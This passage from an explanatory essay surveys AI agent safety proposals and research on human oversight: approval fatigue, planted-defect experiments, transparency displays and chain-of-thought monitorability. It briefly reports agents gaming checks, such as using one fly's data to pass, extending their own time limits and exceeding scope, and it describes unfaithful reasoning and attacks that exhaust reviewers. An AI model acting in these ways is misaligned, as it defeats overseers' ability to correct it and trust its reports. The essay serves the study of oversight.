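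It would have two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and weights each by how simple it is and how well it fits. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. In symbols, the probability of answer *Y* to question *X* is

P(*Y* | *X*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | data)

where the sum runs over all theories *T*. Suppose an office agent proposes to delete some old files. On one theory nobody uses them, so deletion does no harm. On an equally well-supported theory another team relies on them, and the chance of harm is 40 per cent. The average is 20 per cent, and a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the deletion. A system that settled on whichever single theory fitted the data might have reported no risk at all.

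Bengio and colleagues add precautions against hidden goals. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that someone wrote it, not that it is true. Users asking about an election could request the probability of a result on the assumption that nobody would see the answer, so that the system could not favour a self-fulfilling forecast. The system would also give longer theories less initial weight, so ten extra bits, for instance to encode a hidden agenda, would cut a theory's initial weight by a factor of 1,024.

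A predictor without goals is still easy to misuse, because someone could write a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do next and then takes that action. Bengio and colleagues therefore want laws and treaties in addition to the design.

The proposal has since moved closer to agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from a team led by Bengio, argues mathematically that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if it never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers. The argument rests on assumptions that nobody has yet fully tested. According to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement by Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor, although LawZero is now researching such agents. Rob Wiblin, who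 interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the method would be as reliable in practice, and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

### A halt on the way to superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wants governments to stop the advance of AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

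The treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. The institute estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. To make evasion harder, anyone with hardware more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

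Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They admit this is normally a bad idea, but a limit on computation alone would soon stop working, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, developers could match a model that once took 10²⁴ operations with about 1.2 × 10²², barely above the level at which monitoring begins.

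### Where the three proposals part

All three groups think present methods cannot make a highly capable, unrestricted agent safe. None of them wants to ban AI, but they would restrict different things. Mitchell and colleagues would forbid a coding agent that runs without a sandbox on a modest existing model. Bengio and colleagues might tolerate it if it was too limited to escape control, and the treaty, which restricts training and research more than autonomy, would probably allow it. Bengio and colleagues want to build a superhuman predictor with no goals, whereas the treaty would prohibit it if training it took more than 10²⁴ operations. The predictor would not be fully autonomous on Mitchell and colleagues' scale as long as people decided what to do with its answers.

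They also disagree about when restraint could end. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the halt once alignment researchers had years of proven success and broadly agreed that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments might also require progress on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. Scher and colleagues treat alignment as a problem that people can solve once. Mitchell and colleagues set no end point, because they think people should always keep some control. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether anyone can design a safe superintelligent agent, and would use Scientist AI to investigate. If Großmann is right that alignment has no fixed target, governments might never agree that Scher and colleagues' conditions had been met.

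### Competition and forgone benefits

A developer that limits its agents' autonomy may lose customers to one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues accept this and say that rivalry between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems. They propose global coordination, which they expect to be easier if a safer technology can supply many of the same benefits. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Mitchell and colleagues do not address competition.

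The objection shows that one company's restraint would achieve little at the frontier, but it does not show that autonomy is safe. It is also weaker when applied to deployers, because a hospital, for example, can keep an unrestricted agent away from its patient records whatever other hospitals do.

Not building fully autonomous agents would also mean giving up some benefits. Mitchell and colleagues "find no clear benefit" in full autonomy, yet their appendix lists the complete automation of complex processes and possible environmental breakthroughs among its benefits. They may mean that semi-autonomous agents could do almost as much, but they don't show this. Some people hope that human-level AI will help end hunger or climate change, and Mitchell and colleagues reply that such a system should remain under some human control.

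Bengio and colleagues argue that much of science does not need agents, because a predictor could propose theories and suggest the most informative experiments for people to carry out. This is plausible for research, but a predictor cannot run errands. It can estimate whether an expense claim follows the rules, but a person or an agent still has to file the claim.

Scher and colleagues accept the loss because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about something without precedent. A halt lasting decades would also forgo faster medical progress that might have saved lives. It is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk enough to justify that loss, and Scher and colleagues admit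 they cannot predict how well it would stop secret projects.

### What partial autonomy depends on

Semi-autonomous agents are safer only if the remaining human control works. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. A user who has to approve an agent's next step can often compare it only with the agent's own account.

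Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable ways to override agents and new methods of verifying that they stay within their limits. Their preferred alternative depends on these tools, which developers still have to build. Bengio and colleagues would have Scientist AI, which would not get tired, do some of the checking. But it would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and they say more research is needed on whether it could stop an agent that hides its goals.

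Some limits, such as withholding a payment tool, avoid the difficulty because they do not depend on anyone paying attention. The case for restraint is strongest for such limits, and weakest where it counts a person's approval as control on the untested assumption that the person would notice a mistake.

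## Can people supervise agents effectively?

People were failing to notice machines' mistakes long before AI agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which researchers on agents still cite, argues that automating a job turns the person who did it into a supervisor who has to step in when the machine fails. She then gets less practice and follows the work less closely, so the more the machine can do by itself, the less prepared she is to take over. An accountant who files 40 expense claims a week knows what an odd hotel bill looks like. If an agent files the ordinary claims for a year and passes her only the difficult ones, she has to handle those with much less practice than she used to get.

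Later researchers named two ways in which supervision fails, both of which lead to overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, as when the accountant notices a strange total but approves the claim because the agent is normally right. Automation complacency is the tendency to stop monitoring a system closely because it usually works, as when she stops reading the totals.

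*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make supervision even harder. An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them. The person who has to check them is usually the user, who wants the task finished.

### An experiment with planted defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far of whether people notice an agent's mistakes. The study began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students. They said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, and after the AI had done well a few times. Some described prompting and approving without thinking about what the agent was doing. One watched YouTube while it worked. Several realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention, including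 one who found that an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

In the experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent supplied correct code once, code with a silent defect once and code with a visible failure once, in an order that varied between participants. Participants had to pass a set of automatic checks before handing in a task. Code with a silent defect passed these checks, while code with a visible failure did not, and a comment explained the problem. All participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

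Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent) and readily spotted the visible failures. Dissanayake and colleagues give no detection rate for visible failures, and one would mean little, because participants could not submit a task until the checks passed. In the third condition the code was correct, so there were no defects to detect.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to success. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79 per cent) where a silent defect survived, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. The paper reports confidence only for tasks with a silent defect, so readers cannot compare it across the three conditions.

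To explain this gap, Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, which the experimenters measured by asking them. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do, such as reading the code, running it with new inputs or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the defect. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked more than the rules required, yet most of the defects remained.

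| How the silent-defect task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem that was not the actual one | 5 |
| The participant's test exposed the defect, but the participant did not realise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
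| The participant fixed the defect after a targeted test | 26 |
| The participant fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

In one task, the agent had to total each member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have revealed the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. The most common failure was therefore that participants checked the work without identifying what might be wrong with it.

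Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more defects. Participants' ratings of their thoroughness averaged 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not, and were more informative than their confidence. Eye tracking, heart rate and breathing did not reliably predict who would miss a defect.

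Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The sample was small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the tasks were artificial. The share of participants who fixed a defect ranged from 8 per cent for the hardest of the six to 75 per cent for the easiest, so the overall rate of 39 per cent depends as much on the choice of defects as on the participants. One participant admitted to making less effort because nothing important was at stake. On the other hand, the agent supplied faulty code in four of the six tasks, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be at work. The finding about confidence is more robust than the detection rate, because average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50 on all six defects while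 detection varied ninefold.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they act, but people who answer many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

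How carefully people review an agent's commands shows in how many of the dangerous ones they approve. A high overall approval rate does not by itself show inattention, because if 99 out of 100 proposed commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of the total.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main explanation, because even testers early in a session let through about five in six dangerous commands.

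Auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers would have added little as a second layer of protection. According to the published counts, they caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6 per cent.

The results may overstate how careless people are with their own work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product, and cited the results when it made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans from 14 August. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that people asked to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe, but points out that auto mode still lets 11 per cent through.

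The study compares the automated check with typical reviewers rather than careful ones. In its earlier account, Anthropic wrote that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study gives no reason to drop that advice, but it suggests that many people wrongly think they are following it.

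### What experienced users do differently

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how people use Claude Code outside experiments. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.

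Anthropic's interpretation is that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. A beginner approves each step, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users supervise better because they save their attention for when it is needed.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, offers some support. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. In sessions where the user seemed expert in the subject, each prompt set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15 per cent of the time and novices 4 per cent. However, Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user tended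 to correct Claude, so the measure already included skill at catching mistakes. Expertise in a subject is also different from experience with the agent, such as having used it 750 times.

The February figures fit declining attention equally well. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, so interruptions may rise even if she is watching less. According to The Decoder, 32 per cent of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, but 17 per cent were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. On Anthropic's programming interface, some form of human oversight also covered a smaller share of tool calls in complex tasks (67 per cent) than in simple ones (87 per cent). If complex tasks are riskier, well-targeted supervision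 would show the opposite pattern, though a complex task may also contain many harmless steps.

Two other explanations have little to do with supervision. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. People whose early sessions went badly may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

Neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate measures how many mistakes users missed. An experiment could settle whether experience helps users catch mistakes by planting dangerous commands in the sessions of new and experienced users and comparing how many each group caught. The closest existing evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who found that people who often used agents were no better at fixing silent defects. This counts slightly against the idea that use alone makes people better supervisors.

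### Does it help to check the plan first?

Reviewing one plan should be less tiring than reviewing fifty actions, and people seem to take plans more seriously. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake, though, since they may prefer another approach.

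*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in planning helps people judge an agent correctly. The 248 participants were given six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it carried out the plan, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result.

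Involvement did not make participants' trust more accurate. The three riskier tasks all began with flawed plans, and many participants trusted those plans anyway. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well trust matched the plan's quality, group averages ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 on these tasks and from 0.75 to 0.97 on the other three, where the plans were good. Participants trusted plans that sounded plausible, so their trust was accurate when the plan was good.

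Editing the plan sometimes helped. One flawed plan combined two actions in a single step, and the agent then missed one of the transactions. None of the participants who couldn't edit the plan completed this task correctly, while 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit it did. But participants' edits also lowered the average scores of all three plans that had started with the top score of 5. One fell to 4.3 among people who could edit only the plan.

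Letting participants correct the agent's actions clearly helped in one task, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary while carrying it out. Success rose from about 5 per cent to about 23 per cent, so more than three quarters of the participants who could correct the choice still got the wrong result. Across all six tasks, involvement had no consistent effect on success, and participants involved in both planning and execution reported a higher mental workload.

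The agent used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. Newer agents write better plans with fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to find. A flight to Japan would stand out in a shopping plan, but the experiment suggests that users may not notice a subtler error, such as a step that leads the agent to skip one of two payments.

### When more reviews make an agent less safe

If a reviewer's attention runs out, sending them more actions to check could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026) modeled this possibility mathematically in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using a simulated reviewer rather than real people.

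In the model, software scores each proposed action for risk. It allows actions below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, *C*, and then gets steadily worse. The probability that she catches a dangerous action on review number *ℓ* is

r(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. By the 45th review she catches 60 per cent, and from the 65th onwards she catches 20 per cent.

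Turan applied this to 125 actions that he had labelled himself, from harmless file edits to disguised commands that delete data. If the software allows too many actions without review, dangerous ones never reach the reviewer, but if it sends her too many, she is exhausted when the dangerous ones arrive. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best policy sent her 64 per cent of the actions and let through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 57 per cent when she was sent every action. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best policy sent her 72 per cent of the actions and let through 22 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 39 per cent when she was sent every action.

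An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time against a cautious guard that sent most of them to the reviewer. It did not succeed against a guard that sent her only about a quarter of them until the attacker used around twice as many harmless actions.

Turan says these results follow from his assumption that the reviewer tires. He chose how quickly she tires, and in his model she never recovers. About two thirds of his 125 actions were dangerous, a far higher share than in a normal working day. His assumption that she starts out perfect also looks optimistic, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning.

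The model is mainly useful for showing that each review lowers the chance of catching an error in the next one. In the earlier calculation of when a review is worthwhile, that chance was fixed. Counting only the minute it takes to answer an unnecessary request therefore understates the harm it does.

### Does supervising agents erode skill?

Mitchell and colleagues worry that "oversight degrades the overseer", a problem that develops more slowly than fatigue and that rest doesn't fix. People who delegate work to agents get less practice at it. Over the years they lose the knowledge they need to recognise mistakes, and beginners may never acquire it. Supervisors then catch fewer mistakes, although the organisation still counts them as a safeguard.

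They add that the agents could get worse too. Developers use people's approvals as evidence that an agent has done well, and may train later versions on them. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training would favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. Two of the three researchers also helped write the argument against fully autonomous agents. Their concern here is a problem for the semi-autonomous agents they prefer, which rely on people who stay able to supervise.

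The evidence is strongest for the short-term part of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research on automation bias and complacency, and in the experiments described above, people missed errors within a single session. There is much less evidence for lasting skill loss. They cite studies of people who use AI heavily, many of them based on self-reports, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connectivity between brain regions. But writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity during a task does not show that anyone has lost a skill. They cite no study that followed supervisors of agents over months or years and measured their ability before and after. The loop through training is a hypothesis, and they present it as a potential loop.

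The slogan also combines two activities, handing work over and checking it. People lose practice when they hand work over, but they might regain some by checking it. In the experiment with planted defects, participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They did no more checking than before, but they targeted their checks better. Familiarity with the set-up may explain part of the improvement, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that supervising in itself makes people worse at supervising.

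One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they may not have followed. Another difference, which they don't mention, is that users of search engines often find out when a result was wrong. Participants in the experiment improved after someone showed them what they had missed, but most users of agents get no such feedback.

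### Friction, planted errors, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways for developers and deployers to support supervisors. They acknowledge that these methods still need testing on agents, so any judgement of them must rest on indirect evidence.

Deliberate friction makes people think before they approve. The software might ask a user to record her own decision before she sees the agent's, or to answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Research on AI advice suggests that such measures reduce overreliance but may make people like the systems less. Recording a decision first suits advice better than agents, because the user of an agent usually has no answer of her own to record. A question about what could go wrong looks more promising, since most of the silent defects that survived did so because nobody had tested for the right problem.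 A delay alone would probably not have helped in the 23 tasks where participants checked only in a general way. Friction also takes attention, and users would start to click through it if it came with every request, so it belongs on the few actions where an error would be serious.

Planted errors are deliberate mistakes that an organisation inserts into an agent's work to see whether supervisors catch them. An employer normally has no idea how many errors its staff miss, and no other remedy addresses this problem. Anthropic's study used planted commands to measure this. An organisation that knew its reviewers were catching one dangerous command in seven could stop relying on their approval as protection, which would be worthwhile even if the reviewers became no more attentive.

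It is less clear whether planted errors also keep people alert. Participants in the programming experiment fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people and the tasks differed, so this is just a hint that alertness fades fast. If it does, monthly tests would do little to maintain it. Planted errors must also resemble real mistakes without ever taking effect, and staff may learn to spot them. A manager could use the results to punish people, which Mitchell and colleagues recognise as a form of workplace surveillance. A small number of planted errors also gives only a rough estimate of how many mistakes a reviewer catches. If she catches 10 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

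Rotation and enforced breaks are meant to reduce fatigue. Anthropic's study suggests a rough upper limit on their benefit. If every reviewer were as fresh as the testers were early in a session, they would catch about 17 per cent of dangerous commands instead of about 5 per cent, but would still miss most of them. Changing supervisors partway through a task also has a drawback, because the new supervisor does not know what the agent has already read or done.

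Practice means that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they can still judge it. The higher detection rates of skilled programmers make this approach plausible because they show that skill matters, but they do not show that occasional practice preserves it. Even the advanced programmers missed 43 per cent of the silent defects. Practice also takes up time that the organisation bought the agent to save, so a busy department is likely to drop it first. It makes most sense where somebody must be able to take over when the agent fails, as in a hospital.

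Asking people fewer questions has better evidence than any of these four, although much of it comes from Anthropic. Mitchell and colleagues also support this approach, proposing that software check whatever needs no human judgement and that people review related actions together. But asking fewer questions brings back Bainbridge's problem in a new form. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval once the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge a task that has already gone wrong, having seen few of the steps that led there and with little recent practice at rejecting actions.

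## Can people see what an agent is doing and why?

A user who takes over from a stalled agent first has to find out what it has already done. That requires transparency, which means that accurate, usable information is available about what an agent is, what it does and has done, and why. Three audiences need such information, and their needs differ.

During a task, the user has to notice a mistake in time to stop it, so one clear warning may help more than a complete record. An investigator examining an accident has days to work and wants the complete record, including steps that looked unimportant at the time. Regulators and the public care more about the product than about any single task, and want to know how the developer tested it and whether an order or a message came from an agent. A company can meet one group's needs without meeting the others'. For example, a live view of the agent's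 browser helps the user, but it is useless to an investigator if nobody saves it.

### Twelve communication problems

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes what information a user and an agent must exchange to work together reliably. The researchers, seven at Microsoft and one at the Allen Institute for AI, list twelve challenges in three groups.

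| What the agent must convey | What the user must convey | General difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | What the agent should achieve | Helping the user verify the agent's behaviour |
| What it is about to do | Which preferences it should respect | Keeping the agent's behaviour consistent |
| What it is doing now | What it should do differently next time | Choosing the right level of detail |
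| Which side effects it has caused | | Deciding which past interactions matter |
| Whether it achieved the goal | | |

Bansal and colleagues give several examples involving travel, which can be combined into a single business trip. The user gives the agent a destination, her preferred airlines and her meeting times. The agent treats the trip as a holiday and plans scenic flights with several layovers and a resort far from the meeting. She can correct this if she sees the plan before the agent books anything. She also needs to know what the agent is able to do, which is hard to convey. When Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset, it charted simulated data because its programming environment had no internet connection. A user who knew only that ChatGPT could browse the web in other circumstances would have expected real data.

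While arranging the trip, the agent emails hotels to negotiate prices. It might also email the user's boss to ask for a raise, since a bigger budget would pay for a better trip. She can stop that email only if she learns about it before the agent sends it. Afterwards, she has to check that the flights fit the meetings. She also has to find out about changes that a report of only the bookings would leave out, such as a credit card the agent may have signed her up for to get a cheaper fare. Finally, she tells the agent what to do differently next time, and it has to work out which of her complaints apply to every trip and which only to this one.

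Users can miss important actions because an agent reports too little or because it reports too much, and fixing one problem can worsen the other. In one example, an agent that manages storage space deletes important project files without warning. In another, an agent that runs a social media account notifies its user of every draft and scheduling change, and she overlooks the one notice that matters, about a post that now coincides with a sensitive industry event.

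Bansal and colleagues drew this list from earlier research and their own experience of building agents. They do not claim it is complete, and they did not measure how often each problem occurs. The list is most useful as a checklist for designers. Many of the remedies they suggest, such as plan previews, activity summaries and citations, give the user more to read.

### Why showing more can fail

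Samir Passi, who studies human oversight of AI, argued in a 2025 paper that the current approach to transparency in agents is incompatible with effective oversight, according to a summary he co-wrote with Mitchell and colleagues. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) develops the argument using fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory.

The volume of material makes it hard for people to see what an agent is doing. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to read it, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer. The information is also scattered across plans, tool calls and memory.

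Passi and Singh's deeper objection is that developers tend to show whatever the software can easily produce. A scrolling list of tool calls is easy to build, but it does little to help a user notice that the agent has kept a false fact from one of those calls. They want transparency to be "actionable, not exhaustive", so that the display draws attention to the few signs of failure a person can still act on.

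One such sign comes from a laboratory where researchers test agents on data about how fruit flies walk. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so when the lead researcher plots the position of two opposite legs, the lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, he can see at a glance that something went wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot can still look fine when the analysis is wrong. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them attaches every label to the wrong video frame. A cue like this catches the errors that someone has anticipated. It also depends on knowing how flies walk, and the developer of a general-purpose agent cannot supply that kind of knowledge for every job.

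*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies that tested this more directly, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. They began with the ordinary display of Magentic-UI, which lists the agent's steps with summaries in between. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of them reached the right figure.

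The researchers then tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's process, a short text citing evidence for the answer, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the citations and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each design was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can carry out a sensible step badly, and the flowchart did not show when this had happened.

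In the last study, a new display based on the checklist helped people find errors faster but barely improved their overall accuracy. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident in the agent than those who missed one with the old display.

These results support Passi's claim that a visible process can create false confidence. But they don't support hiding the process, because participants also used it to find errors. With the checklist, they felt cut off from the context and went back to the full record more often than with the other designs. A summary that leads into the details is probably better than a summary or the details alone, though the last study suggests that even a well-liked display can raise confidence without raising accuracy.

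People who cannot read everything an agent produces take shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use programming agents. Some had trouble reviewing the agent's code and treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although tests can miss silent defects. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the developers also treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Displaying the plan more prominently would encourage that habit.

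### What an investigator can learn from a log

A log records which tool the agent called, with what input, when, and with what result. An explanation is an account of why the agent acted as it did. Ordinary software can write the log, but the explanation usually comes from the model being investigated.

Even a log can mislead if it repeats the agent's account. In one of the Magentic-UI sessions, a user ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The user believed the on-screen record, which listed three items as added to the cart, although the cart contained only two. A log entry from the shop's website would have shown the mistake. Investigators therefore need records of what changed in the environment as well as what the agent reported.

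In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, one agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results across the group, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reconstructed the agent's steps.

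Such a reconstruction shows what the agent did but not why. The agent may have misunderstood the instruction, or its training may have favoured whatever produced an acceptable number with the least work. A clearer instruction would fix a misunderstanding but do little about a problem caused by training. Sakana AI, a company that built an agent to automate research, saw a similar case. When experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, and the record of the edit does not include the reason for it.

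### Does a model's written reasoning give the real reason?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects what drove the action. It might be unfaithful for several reasons, even though it looks like an explanation of the action.

A language model produces text through a long numerical calculation, and the words are only part of the result. The model's earlier words become part of its input, so they can influence what it does next, but other parts of the input can also influence its actions without appearing in the text. Training makes this worse if it rewards reasoning that looks good to a reader, because a plausible justification then gets the same reward as the true one.

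Researchers can test for this by changing the input. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are old, so we can infer little about current ones from these percentages, but the results show that a fluent chain of thought can omit the factor that decided the answer.

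An explanation that someone requests after the task is even weaker evidence, because it can't have influenced what the model did. Passi and Singh treat chains of thought as explanations of this kind and call them a poor substitute for reliable records. Their criticism fits after-the-fact explanations best, because reasoning that a model writes before it acts may have influenced the action.

This difference is central to the argument of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies, universities and safety organisations. The paper defines "monitorability" as how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect or predict bad behaviour, which does not require the text to be complete. It gives two reasons why reading the reasoning should work. On hard tasks, current models need the written text as working memory, so some of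 the reasoning that matters has to appear in it. On easier tasks, models could do without the text, but they often write down their intentions anyway. One example is the OpenAI agent that admitted in writing to exceeding its scope in the attack on Hugging Face.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only results may let the text drift away from ordinary language. Penalising suspicious reasoning during training may remove the suspicious words without changing the behaviour, as Shah and colleagues also warned. New designs might reason mostly in numbers that nobody can read. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They do not propose relying on this method alone.

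In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, the kind of loss that the 2025 paper had warned about. The argument from working memory weakens as models get better at solving hard problems without writing anything down. Investigators should treat an admission of a harmful plan in a chain of thought as strong evidence of that plan, but innocent reasoning as weak evidence that there was no such plan.

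### What developers tell the public

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic account of what outsiders can learn about AI agents. It covers 30 agents available at the end of 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers selected them from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that were open to the public, could pursue complex goals with limited supervision, and either attracted wide interest or came from a major developer. They looked for 45 items of information about each agent, from its release date to its emergency stop.

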